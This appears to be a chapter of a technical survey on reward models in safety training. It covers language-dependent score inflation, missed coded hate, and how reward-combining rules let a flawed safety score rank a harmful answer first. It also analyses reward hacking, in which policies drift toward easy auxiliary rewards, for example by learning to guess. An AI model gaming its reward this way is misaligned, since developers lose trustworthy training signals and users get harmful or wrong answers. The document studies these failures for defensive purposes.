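A reward model can be accurate within each language and still give some languages much higher scores than others. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, 2026) scored the same prompts and responses in 23 languages with four reward models and four AI judges. They found higher scores for languages with less text on the web. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to score high, and English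 scored lowest.

Developers often use a score cutoff to decide which responses to accept, so a shift in scores between languages can greatly change what gets accepted. Under a single cutoff for all languages, the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B accepted 23% of responses to safety prompts in English and 67% of the same responses in Ukrainian. Its ranking accuracy, the usual test, was high in both languages, at 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian. In both languages, it correctly ranked a response that challenged the premise of a loaded question about free speech above one that accepted the premise. But the worse response scored −4.51 in English, below the cutoff, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it. Two AI judges that Zhou and colleagues tested separately, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed gaps of 20 and 33 percentage points between their most and least accepted languages on safety prompts.

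This is a bias in the matched-pair sense, since changing only the language changes the score. Unfamiliarity seems to be part of the cause, because the languages that the underlying language model found harder to predict also received higher scores.

The extra points may affect training less than they affect a cutoff. If every response in a group is in Ukrainian, the extra points largely cancel out because the whole group shares them. They would matter if the policy sometimes changed language, because the change would then earn reward. Zhou and colleagues raise this possibility, but they did not train a policy to test it.

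Correcting each language separately reduced the gap in acceptance by 60.9% on average. This requires a program that detects the language, and such a program can misclassify mixed-language text. On prompts that combined English and Hindi, the detector labelled 44% as English, and acceptance rose from the intended 50% to 75%.

The "lower-resource" languages in these tests still have a fair amount of text online. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tests models that judge text and images, counts none of M-RewardBench's languages as low-resource, so it adds Kazakh. Reward models could do considerably worse in languages with very little text online.

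### Implied and coded hate

Hateful text can express an unfamiliar meaning in ordinary words. *Cracking the Code* (2025) distinguishes explicit hate speech, which typically contains derogatory language, from implicit hate speech, which disguises its message. A writer can suggest that a group is lazy or criminal through a stereotype, an insinuation or a code word, without using a slur. *When to Invoke* (2026) reports that models often miss such cues and rely on superficial associations with the names of demographic groups.

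*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audited AutoMod, the automatic chat filter on the streaming site Twitch. It took 110 offensive posts without slurs that AutoMod had let through, and tested what happened when slurs replaced the neutral names of groups. It concluded that AutoMod relies on slurs to detect hate and takes little account of context. AutoMod only filters messages, but a toxicity classifier with the same weakness, used as a reward model, would give a slur-free insult a good safety score. A policy trained on such scores could learn to produce hateful content in polite wording.

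*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research that used reinforcement learning to train language models to produce varied, implicitly toxic text that standard classifiers missed. Because the researchers deliberately sought such text, their result shows that a model can learn to write it, but not that ordinary safety training would accidentally teach a model to do so.

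Reliance on wording can also lead reward models to give low scores to useful explanations of harmful content. Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026), in *HARM*, asked four language models to explain why social media posts were or were not offensive. The models saw the post alone, with a label marking it as offensive or not, or with both the label and a human note on the group and stereotype involved. Existing reward models gave lower scores to explanations written with more of this information, which were often more explicit about the stereotype. People who checked a sample tended to prefer the better-informed explanations, though not consistently. A model trained on these scores might learn to be vague about why a post is hateful, which would make it less useful to a moderator.

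Vecchi and colleagues built a reward model that reweights quality scores from an existing one, and it ranked the fuller explanations higher. This result partly follows from its training labels, which assume that more information makes an explanation of an offensive post better. It is harder to say whether the model can also tell a frank explanation of a stereotype from a statement that endorses it, as a safety component would have to.

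### Prompts from a new distribution

The failures so far involve unusual responses, but a reward model can also receive unfamiliar inputs because the prompts come from a different source than its training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained reward models on one collection of preference data, then used prompts from another to train policies and to run best-of-n with n from 1 to 405. The policy and the reward models all started from Gemma-2B, a small language model. To track real quality, they used a larger "gold" reward model trained on data from the same collection as the new prompts.

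ODIN and GRM, two methods designed to resist reward hacking, each improved the gold score in only one of two settings. ODIN learns separate scores for quality and length, so that answers are not rated higher just for being long. Its gold score rose modestly under best-of-n but fell during policy training. GRM trains the reward model to keep generating text as well as scoring it, which is meant to preserve what the underlying language model learned. Its gold score rose during policy training but fell as best-of-n drew more responses. A developer who tested either method only in the setting where its score rose could have concluded that it worked.

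Zhang and colleagues suspected that a simple choice between two responses carries too little information about why one is better. They added a second set of data, in which people had rated responses for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. One network learned both tasks, with one output for the pairwise choice and another for the attribute ratings. Training minimised the sum of two errors:

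average of −log P(annotator prefers chosen to rejected) + average of ‖predicted ratings − human ratings‖²

Both outputs use the same internal features, so those features have to capture several aspects of quality. This improves the pairwise output even when developers use it alone. With joint training, the gold score kept rising under both policy training and best-of-n.

Training two separate models and combining their scores was less successful. This method beat ODIN and GRM, but under best-of-n it did worse than an ordinary preference model alone, because the weak attribute model made the combined score worse. Adding a model that scores inaccurately can therefore make a reward worse, even when the attribute it is meant to measure is useful.

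Joint training also improved accuracy on RewardBench's safety items, from 66.2% to 81.1% with 40,000 preference pairs and from 73.8% to 78.8% with 400,000. The attribute ratings in the smaller experiment came from HelpSteer2, which Wu and colleagues describe as lacking explicit safety examples. Richer ratings of ordinary conversations apparently helped the reward model score safety items more accurately.

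The weakness of the reward model seems to have contributed to the failures at least as much as the unfamiliar prompts did. When Zhang and colleagues used familiar prompts, the gold score of the ordinary Gemma-2B preference model also rose and then fell during training. When they built the reward models on the stronger Mistral-7B instead, neither the ordinary model nor GRM showed clear reward hacking on the new prompts. The gold score comes from another reward model and measures general quality, so these experiments do not show that any policy became more harmful.

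### Abstaining and penalising uncertainty

The most obvious remedy is to let a reward model abstain when it cannot judge an answer. None of the experiments above tried this, and it leaves the developer with a difficult choice about how to treat the missing score. In the earlier example of the user who wants to lose ten kilos, helpfulness has a weight of 0.6 and safety has a weight of 0.4. Suppose that a fifth answer, in an unfamiliar form, scores 0.9 for helpfulness and the safety model abstains. If the developer uses the helpfulness score alone, this answer gets 0.90 and ranks above the moderate plan at 0.80, however dangerous it may be. If the developer treats the missing score as zero, the answer gets 0.54 and ranks below the crash diet at 0.60, even if it is harmless.

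Dropping such responses from training avoids both outcomes, but the policy then learns nothing from them. Sending them to human reviewers would be better where affordable. Both options require the reward model to detect when it cannot judge a response, and the empty-response experiments suggest that this is difficult. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B marked empty responses correct about 95% of the time, even after a majority vote over five reasoned verdicts. Checking for disagreement between repeated verdicts would probably have missed many of these errors.

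A gentler version subtracts a penalty from the score r, giving r − λ·u, where u is the score's uncertainty and λ sets the penalty's strength. The language results offer some support for this approach. Zhou and colleagues measured uncertainty by how unlikely a response was under the underlying language model, and by how much a reward model's separate outputs differed. On both measures, languages with more uncertainty had higher average scores, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.73. A penalty would lower those inflated scores.

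Within a single language, the pattern often reversed. In the chat categories, more surprising responses mostly got lower scores already, so a penalty on surprise would lower those scores further. Language still predicted the score after Zhou and colleagues accounted for surprise, so the penalty would leave part of the gap in place. They measured these relationships but did not test a penalty in training. Their measure also adds up the surprise of every token, which suits comparisons between translations but would penalise longer answers within one language.

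Both remedies disadvantage people whose language or writing style is rare in the training data. A strong penalty could teach a chatbot to answer them with short, formulaic text, because the reward model can score such text with confidence.

### Searching for failures and retraining on them

Developers can look for the inputs that a particular reward model gets wrong, rather than guard against every unfamiliar input. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, automated this search with a method called REFORM. It starts with a policy that writes the kind of responses annotators prefer, and steers it toward words that are likely under that policy but lower the reward model's score. This can produce a good response that scores below a bad one. To find bad responses with high scores, REFORM steers a policy trained on reversed preferences toward words that raise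 the score. It keeps only the cases where the reward model ranks the bad response above the good one, labels them correctly and adds them to the training data.

Pathmanathan and Huang applied this to two datasets about helpful and harmless behaviour, searching only around the 5% of training pairs that the reward model had fitted best. This added about a tenth to the training data, and they trained a new reward model on the enlarged set. They then changed the wording of test responses, for example by padding them, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling harmful words. On average, the new reward model lost less accuracy than the original or a model trained with a competing method, which used about eight times the original amount of data. It did slightly worse when the change involved capital letters.

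Accuracy on unchanged text fell slightly, from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each test had 512 pairs, so these drops are about three and nine pairs and could be due to chance.

Unlike most work on unfamiliar inputs, this study also measured whether the resulting policies were harmful. Google's Gemini model rated how harmful responses were after best-of-16 selection and after two kinds of policy training. In these tests, responses produced with the corrected, more robust reward model were about as harmful as those produced with the original, or slightly less so. The improvement in the policies was much smaller than the improvement in the reward model.

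Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that the method makes a reward model robust in general. The method finds examples of failure without explaining them, and no search can cover every possible text. It also builds its examples from words that one of its policies is likely to write, so it is poorly suited to finding failures in languages or coded expressions that those policies rarely use. Even after the correction, the reward models ranked about a third of ordinary test pairs differently from the human annotators.

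## How each combining rule passes on a component's error

When a component gives a response the wrong score, the combining rule determines how much that error affects the combined score. The same error can leave two responses in the right order under one rule and reverse them under another.

Suppose a user asks how to get into someone else's email account, and the policy writes two answers. The safe answer explains how account owners recover a lost password but offers no way around the checks. It only partly does what the user asked, so its helpfulness is 0.5 and its safety is 1.0. The harmful answer gives a complete method, with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a true safety of 0. These scores are invented and run from 0 to 1. If the two answers form the whole group, the one with the higher reward gets a group-relative advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however small the difference, so an error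 matters here once it is large enough to reverse which answer has the higher reward.

### The five rules

In the formulas below, h is the helpfulness score and s is the safety score. With these two scores, the weighted sum is:

R = w_h·h + w_s·s

*SafeSearch* (2025) uses a weighted sum to train agents that answer questions with a search engine. On safety prompts, it adds a weighted score for the agent's search queries to a score for the final answer, because scoring the answer alone does not teach the agent to keep its queries safe.

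OpenAI's safe-completions training, which it used for GPT-5, multiplies the scores:

R = h·s

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the safety score is 1 for full compliance with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline one. An answer can score well on helpfulness either by doing what the user asked or by declining and offering useful alternatives.

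The weighted geometric mean, h^w_h · s^w_s, is closely related to the product. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) uses it to train a ranking system, and raises very low scores to a small positive floor so that no single score can make the reward zero. With equal weights and no floor, the geometric mean is the square root of the product, so it ranks answers in the same order.

The minimum rule takes whichever score is lower:

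R = min(h, s)

*C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to design molecules, puts forward a smoothed version of the minimum as an alternative to averaging. For chat, the Qwen team used a variant in which a safety classifier sets a ceiling on the helpfulness score. This is the reward in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* that brought Qwen3-4B's refusals back down:

R = min(−10, h) if the classifier labels the reasoning or the answer unsafe
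R = min(−5, h) if it labels the answer a refusal
R = h otherwise

Here h comes from a separate helpfulness model and is not limited to the range from 0 to 1.

A threshold rule switches between scores. Meta trained the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023) with this one:

R = s if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw unsafe responses, or if s < 0.15
R = h otherwise

The last rule sets a limit on harm and maximises helpfulness within it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a cost model whose score c is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. Training looks for the policy that maximises

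average of h(x, y), subject to: average of c(x, y) + d ≤ 0

where d sets how strict the limit is. In practice, training raises the average of h − λ·c. It increases λ when the policy breaks the limit and lowers λ when the policy is well within it. At any moment this is a weighted sum, but the weight on harm changes as training goes on.

### When a harmful answer gets a good safety score

Now suppose the safety model gives the harmful answer 0.8 instead of 0, perhaps because the answer is in a language or style the model cannot score accurately. The table shows the reward for each answer and how high the harmful answer's safety score must be for that answer to rank first.

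| Rule | Safe answer | Harmful answer, correct scores | Harmful answer, safety scored 0.8 | Harmful answer ranks first when its safety score is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.85 | above 0.60 |
| Product | 0.50 | 0 | 0.72 | above 0.56 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 | above 0.50 |
| Threshold, untagged prompt | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.15 or more |
| Threshold, tagged prompt | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 | never (a tie at 1.0) |

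Every rule ranks the safe answer higher when the scores are correct, but only the threshold rule on a tagged prompt still does so with the error. The table omits the constraint because its result depends on λ. If the cost is c = 0.5 − s and λ is 1, the constraint ranks the answers the same way as the equal-weight sum.

The sum tolerates a larger safety error than the product, and the product a larger one than the minimum. This holds for more than these particular numbers. Call the safe answer's helpfulness a and the harmful answer's helpfulness b, with b the larger, and let the safe answer have a perfect safety score. The harmful answer ranks first when its safety score exceeds

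1 − (b − a) under the equal-weight sum
a / b under the product
a under the minimum

The first value exceeds the second by (1 − b)(1 − a/b), which is never negative when scores run from 0 to 1, and a/b is always at least a. Under the product and the minimum, the safe answer's reward is only as high as its helpfulness score, so the harmful answer has a lower reward to beat.

All three rules tolerate less error from the safety model when the safe answer is less helpful. If the safe answer is close to a refusal, with a helpfulness of 0.1, the harmful answer ranks first once its safety score reaches 0.20 under the sum, 0.11 under the product and 0.10 under the minimum. As a side benefit, OpenAI's decision to count useful alternatives as helpful raises the reward for safe answers, so the safety model has to make a bigger error before a harmful answer ranks first.

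Weights can matter more than the choice of formula. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, the harmful answer needs a safety score of only 0.07 to rank first under the sum, and about 0.25 under the geometric mean. Raising the safety weight to 0.8 increases the score needed under the sum to 0.90, but it also increases the effect of the safety model's false alarms.

The untagged threshold rule tolerates the least error. Once the harmful answer's safety score reaches 0.15, the rule ignores safety and gives the answer its full helpfulness score of 0.9 as the reward, which is higher than under any other rule in the table. Meta found that 89% of the responses in its own safety test set that scored below its 0.15 cut-off were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored that low. On an untagged prompt, the rule would have scored the other 45% on helpfulness alone.

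That 45% doesn't measure how often the finished models produced harmful text. Meta tagged prompts that it thought might draw unsafe answers, so many of these responses would have received their safety score anyway. Meta also compared its reward models with a more general one trained on public preference data and saw no sign that its scores were drifting from human preferences. But a check on overall preferences could have missed a small number of harmful answers to untagged prompts.

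The Qwen team's rule depends on the classifier's label, so an error by the classifier matters only if it changes that label. Suppose the helpfulness model gives the safe answer 1 and the harmful answer 3. The harmful answer's reward is −10 if the classifier labels it unsafe, but if the classifier mistakenly labels it safe, its reward is 3 and it ranks first.

With Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode on, the Qwen team's two outside judges again differed, with WildGuard rating 97.4% of the trained model's answers safe and the larger Qwen model rating 83.4% safe. Some of the answers that only the larger Qwen model rejected may be harmful ones that the training classifier missed. Others may have been rejected only because the larger model applies a stricter standard.

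### When a helpfulness score is wrong, or a safe answer raises a false alarm

The product, the minimum and the threshold contain errors in helpfulness much better than the sum does. In the earlier example of a sum with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, correct scores give the safe answer 0.65 and the harmful answer 0.63. If the helpfulness model scores the harmful answer at 1.0 instead of 0.9, its reward rises to 0.70 and it ranks first. Any helpfulness score above about 0.93, an error of only 0.03, would also rank it first.

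The product gives the overrated answer 1.0 × 0 = 0. The minimum also gives it 0, and the threshold rule does too because a safety score of 0 is below the cut-off. As long as the safety model gives the harmful answer a 0, overrating its helpfulness cannot raise the combined score under any of these three rules.

At equal weights, the sum withstands this error too, because the harmful answer would need a helpfulness score above 1.5, which is higher than the scale's maximum. A learned preference model can give a score of any size, so a developer who adds its raw output to a safety score between 0 and 1 doesn't have this protection.

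The safety model can also score the safe answer too low, for example if it treats a dialect or the name of a minority group as a sign of toxicity. If the safe answer's safety score falls from 1.0 to 0 and the harmful answer's score is correct, the equal-weight sum gives the safe answer 0.25 and the harmful one 0.45, so the policy learns to write the harmful answer. The product, the minimum and the threshold rule give both answers 0, so the policy learns nothing from the pair. This is better, but small remaining errors can then decide the order. For example, a safety score of 0.01 for the harmful answer would put it first.

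The Qwen team's rule has this kind of weakness with refusals because it caps their reward but sets no minimum. If the helpfulness model scored a refusal at −12, the refusal would get a reward of −12 and rank below an unsafe answer at −10. Whether this can happen depends on how low that model's scores go.

A developer who distrusts the helpfulness model should therefore choose the product, the minimum or a threshold. If the safety model is the one that errs, none of these three rules helps, and the equal-weight sum only tolerates a somewhat larger error. Scoring the prompt on safety alone is the strongest protection, because the harmful answer can then at most tie with a safe one. But training then doesn't reward usefulness on such prompts, since a flat refusal scores as high as the best safe answer.

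### Limits on average harm

The constraint Dai and colleagues first wrote required every response to have a cost of zero or less. They replaced it with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about every possible response. Annotators labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately so that they did not have to trade one against the other. Human evaluators found that a small chat model, Alpaca-7B, was more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of training.

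Averaging costs can hide unsafe responses even when every cost is correct. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example with two prompts, the response to one has a cost of −10 and the response to the other has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, although the second response is unsafe.

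The researchers also tested the average constraint in training. They started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make the model safer. Their own method replaces the average of c, the cost of a response, with the average of max(c, 0), so a very safe response can no longer offset an unsafe one. This method reduced the number of unsafe responses.

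This remedy does not help when the cost model misses the harm. Peng and colleagues' method rewards a response for helpfulness alone when its measured cost is zero or less, much as Meta's threshold rule does for responses to untagged prompts. Their experiment could not reveal harm that the cost model missed, because it counted a response as safe whenever its measured cost was zero or less.

The email example shows how much harm can accumulate unnoticed. Suppose every prompt has one safe and one harmful answer with the scores given earlier, the cost is c = 0.5 − s, and there is no drift penalty. The safe answer has a cost of −0.5 and the harmful one has a cost of 0.5. With d set to 0.4, the policy can give the harmful answer to at most 10% of prompts.

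Now suppose that on a fifth of the prompts, the safety model scores the harmful answer 0.8, which makes its cost −0.3. On any prompt, choosing the harmful answer over the safe one gains 0.4 in helpfulness. This adds 1.0 to the measured cost where the safety model works, but only 0.2 where it fails. Training therefore produces harmful answers first on the prompts where the safety model fails, because the same gain in helpfulness adds less measured cost there.

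If the policy gives the harmful answer to every prompt in that fifth, the average cost is −0.46. Adding d gives −0.06, which is still within the limit. The policy can therefore also give harmful answers to another 6% of prompts, where the safety model works correctly. The true rate of harmful answers is then 26%, although the limit should have held it to 10%.

The extra 6% comes from the way λ adjusts. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, updates λ using a moving average of the cost model's output. When the cost model misses harm, that average is too low, so λ falls and the penalty weakens on every prompt. If λ were fixed at 1 in the example, harmful answers would stay at 20%, as they would under Peng and colleagues' method.

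Later work has mostly changed how strictly training enforces the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint, and adds a probabilistic guarantee. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost during text generation. A guarantee about measured cost is useful only to the extent that the measurement is accurate, and the email example would easily satisfy such a guarantee.

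Finding the missed harm requires new data. From their second round onward, Dai and colleagues asked researchers to attack the current model and added the prompts that exposed new weaknesses. They then collected new human labels and retrained both the reward model and the cost model. This can correct the cost model's mistakes if the researchers try prompts that expose them.

### Prompts sent to the wrong component

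Several of these systems select which component to use before scoring any response. Meta's threshold rule does this through tags on prompts, and OpenAI applies its product rule only to prompts it considers safety-related. *SafeSearch* assigns rewards by dataset, with one set of prompts for usefulness and another for safety. In each case, the choice depends on a label for the prompt, and that label can be wrong.

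*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* shows what is at stake. Its method, TARS, gives responses to harmful prompts only a safety score and responses to harmless prompts only a helpfulness score:

R = f · s if the prompt is labelled harmful
R = f · h if the prompt is labelled harmless

Here f is 1 if the response has the right format and 0 otherwise. If the email prompt is labelled "harmful", the safe answer gets 1.0 and the harmful one gets 0. If the label is "harmless", the safe answer gets 0.5 and the harmful one gets 0.9. In that case the safety model never scores the response, even though every component has scored correctly.

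Such labels are hardest to get right for prompts near the boundary, and TARS deliberately includes many of these. Its harmless set draws on OR-Bench, whose prompts sound dangerous but should be safe to answer. Language models produced these prompts by rewriting harmful ones, then filtered the results. TARS would train the policy only for helpfulness on any prompt that was still harmful after filtering. Including the ambiguous prompts still reduced refusals while keeping the model about as safe.

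The opposite mistake, labelling a harmless prompt as harmful, mainly leads to refusals, as Qwen's safety-only reward did. The TARS team saw the same result when it trained on harmful prompts alone. TARS also treats any harmfulness score below 0.1 as perfectly safe, to let the policy explore more freely. A harmful answer that the moderation service mistakenly scores below 0.1 therefore counts as being as safe as a harmless one.

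A routing rule can limit the damage from a mislabeled prompt by checking safety under every label. *Self-ReSET* (2026) gives a reward of 1 to any safe response to a harmful prompt, and to any response to a benign prompt that is safe and not a refusal. If the email prompt is mislabeled as benign, the harmful answer still gets 0 and the safe partial answer gets 1, but a refusal also gets 0. If the policy can write only refusals and harmful answers to that prompt, it learns nothing from it, which is still much better than learning to comply.

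### Results of safe-completions training

The most detailed results for the product rule come from OpenAI's own tests in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, which compares two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, both models resemble OpenAI's o4-mini and differ only in safety training, as one was trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The production pair is o3, which OpenAI trained with refusals, and GPT-5 Thinking. These two differ in many other ways, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the training method.

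OpenAI drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and generated four answers to each. A reasoning model graded the answers and sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use. Dual-use prompts, such as a request for the exact current needed to ignite a firework from a distance, can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

In the controlled pair, safe-completions training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on other prompts about the same overall. Answers to malicious prompts about illicit activity were unsafe slightly more often, though OpenAI thinks these extra failures were probably less severe. Safe answers to malicious prompts became more helpful, by more than a point on a four-point scale. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones.

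Human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| | Refusal-trained, controlled | Safe-completions, controlled | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. The reviewers' ratings are valuable because an automatic grader may miss the same problems that the reward model misses.

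The remaining failures were also milder. OpenAI tested 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of which only looked dangerous. Of o3's unsafe answers, 42.7% posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled pair, safety on these prompts was about equal, and safe answers were roughly half a point more helpful.

A graded safety score under the product rule should make failures milder, because a severe violation earns nothing while a borderline one keeps part of its reward. But besides changing the formula, OpenAI trained the model before reinforcement learning on examples of full answers, answers in general terms, and refusals that suggested alternatives. Those examples alone could have made the failures milder.

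These tests support the safe-completions method as a whole over refusal training. They do not show that multiplying the scores works better than adding them, because OpenAI did not train a version that adds them. OpenAI also did not add deliberate errors to the safety score, so no one has checked the 0.56 calculated in the worked example against a trained model.

### How much safety weight it takes

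*DeAL* (Huang, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) varied the weighted sum more directly in an older experiment on text generation. It used reward models to steer a language model, MPT-7B-instruct, without training it. At each step, the method takes the most likely next tokens, continues the text a little way from each, and scores the continuations. It then chooses the token with the best combination of likelihood and reward.

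The reward was a weighted sum of the scores from two small reward models, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness. Human annotators judged the answers to HarmfulQ, a set of malicious questions, and to two test sets from HH-RLHF, a public collection of preference data.

| Weight on harmlessness | Harmless answers, HarmfulQ | Harmless answers, HH-RLHF | Helpful answers, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
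| 1.00 | 100% | 57% | 23% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 57% | 34% |
| 0.50 | 77% | 57% | 48% |
| 0.25 | 43% | 40% | 67% |
| 0 | 20% | 37% | 77% |

The helpfulness weight brings each row's total to 1, except in the fourth row, where the paper prints 0.50 instead of 0.75, probably by mistake.

The harmlessness weight needed to stop a harmful answer varied by subject. When asked how to buy stolen goods, the model suggested places to look at a weight of 0.25, but at 0.50 it said only that buying them is illegal. When asked about the benefits of joining a neo-Nazi organisation, it still praised the sense of community at 0.50 but not at 0.75. It also didn't decline a question about illegal ways to express anti-immigration views until the weight reached 0.75. This last case is a weak example of harm, because at a weight of zero the model suggested legal activities such as writing to a newspaper.

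Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the language model, which they consider more inclined to produce harmful text on some topics. The reward models could also be responsible. Leaving likelihood aside, a weighted sum ranks the safe answer higher only if the safety weight exceeds

helpfulness gap / (helpfulness gap + safety gap)

where each gap is the difference between the two answers' scores. In the email example, the helpfulness gap is 0.4. With a correct safety gap of 1.0, a safety weight of 0.29 is enough. If the safety model gives the harmful answer 0.8, the safety gap shrinks to 0.2 and the required weight rises to 0.67. A safety model that is less sensitive to neo-Nazi recruitment than to theft would produce the pattern that Huang and colleagues saw, and so would a helpfulness model that gives an unusually high score to the recruitment answer. Their three examples cannot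 distinguish between these explanations.

A developer who sets one weight for all subjects will therefore set it too low for some or needlessly high for others. On the HH-RLHF harmlessness test, raising the weight on harmlessness from 0.50 to 1.00, where helpfulness no longer counted, left the share of harmless answers at 57%. A single reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness preferences reached 67% on the same test.

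## When sound rewards are combined badly

Training can drift from its main goal even when every component scores correctly. The policy should come to favour behaviour that earns an auxiliary reward and neglects the primary one if three conditions hold. First, the auxiliary reward is easier to earn, as a short answer is easier to write than a correct one. Second, the combining rule gives equal credit for earning either reward. Third, training makes behaviour that earns more reward on average more frequent, which gives it more chances to be reinforced.

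### The two-reward model

Li and colleagues proved this argument's conclusion in a simple mathematical model. Each reward is either 0 or 1. For a given prompt, the policy can pursue the auxiliary reward, pursue the primary reward, or do something that earns neither. A response that pursues the auxiliary reward always earns it.

In this task, the compatibility, η, is the chance that a response earns both rewards, whichever one it pursues. The primary success rate, ρ, is the chance that a response pursuing the primary reward earns it in the remaining cases. In the table, η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9, and the rewards are averaged.

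| Outcome | Combined reward | Chance when pursuing the auxiliary reward | Chance when pursuing the primary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns both | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Earns the auxiliary reward only | 0.5 | 90% | 0% |
| Earns the primary reward only | 0.5 | 0% | 81% |
| Earns neither | 0 | 0% | 9% |
| Average combined reward | | 0.55 | 0.505 |

Pursuing the primary reward earns it 91% of the time, against 10% for the alternative, yet the average reward is 0.045 lower. The whole gap comes from the 9% of responses that attempt the hard task and fail. In general, it is

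(1 − η) · (1 − ρ) · (credit for one success − credit for none)

which here is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5.

The theorem covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike, scores one success higher than none, and scores two at least as high as one. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO training in this model ends with the policy always pursuing the auxiliary reward, wherever it starts. Li and colleagues computed the path for a policy that began by pursuing the primary reward 45% of the time and the auxiliary reward 5% of the time. The primary behaviour grew at first, so training would have looked successful to a developer who checked early. The auxiliary behaviour then replaced it, reaching 99% after about 10,000 steps.

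The proof describes where training ends up, but getting there can take a very long time when the gap is small. With η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, training from one starting policy took a million steps. The proof also uses the average training step and leaves out random sampling and the drift penalty. Only experiments can show how much of the predicted effect appears in a training run of ordinary length.

Whether the outcome counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. A developer who values brevity as much as correctness should prefer the auxiliary behaviour, which scores 0.55 against 0.505 for the primary behaviour. If correctness matters nine times as much, the auxiliary behaviour scores 0.19 and the primary behaviour 0.83, so training has gone badly wrong. One could object that this second developer simply chose the wrong weights and should have used 0.9 for correctness and 0.1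 for brevity.

### Why a small weight may not help

GRPO computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel out a small weight on one of the rewards. Suppose the policy writes four wrong answers to a hard problem and only one is short. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.025 and their standard deviation is about 0.043, so the short answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. A weight of 1 would give the same advantages.

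The weight works when the group includes a correct answer. If one of the long answers is correct, the rewards are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.9. The correct answer then gets an advantage of +1.72, and the short wrong one gets −0.40. How often a group has no correct answer depends on how hard the problem is. With groups of eight, 0.4% of groups have no correct answer if the policy solves the problem half the time, and 66% have none if it solves the problem 5% of the time.

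Li and colleagues calculated how small the auxiliary weight must be when no response can earn both rewards. With a primary success rate of 0.75 or more, any auxiliary weight below the primary weight is small enough. At 0.5, it must be less than 52% or 29% of the primary weight, depending on the starting policy. At 0.2 or below, even an auxiliary weight one-thousandth of the primary weight failed from both starting policies they tried.

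Since training prompts usually range from easy to hard, no single weight is safe for all of them in this model. But the calculation treats each prompt separately, while a real policy shares its parameters across prompts. Training on easy problems could therefore keep the policy from learning bad behavior on hard ones, or bad behavior learned on hard problems could spread to other prompts.

Another option is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. In the two-reward model, this variant settles on the primary behaviour whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight is below ρ. Li and colleagues trained language models with it only at equal weights, and it failed there, as the other methods did.

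### Experiments on mathematics and code

To test the prediction, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps. The primary reward was 1 for a correct final answer, and the auxiliary reward was 1 for a response under 200 tokens. A developer might reasonably want both, and some correct solutions are that short. The table gives the share of new problems that each policy solved within four tries.

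| Training reward | Solved within four tries | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Average of the two | 0.220 | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 |
| Brevity credited only if correct | 0.581 | 175 |

The policies with nine-token responses had learned to guess. A smaller model trained on the sum of the same rewards was asked for the remainder of 46^925 divided by 21. It answered 1 without showing any working, but the correct answer is 4.

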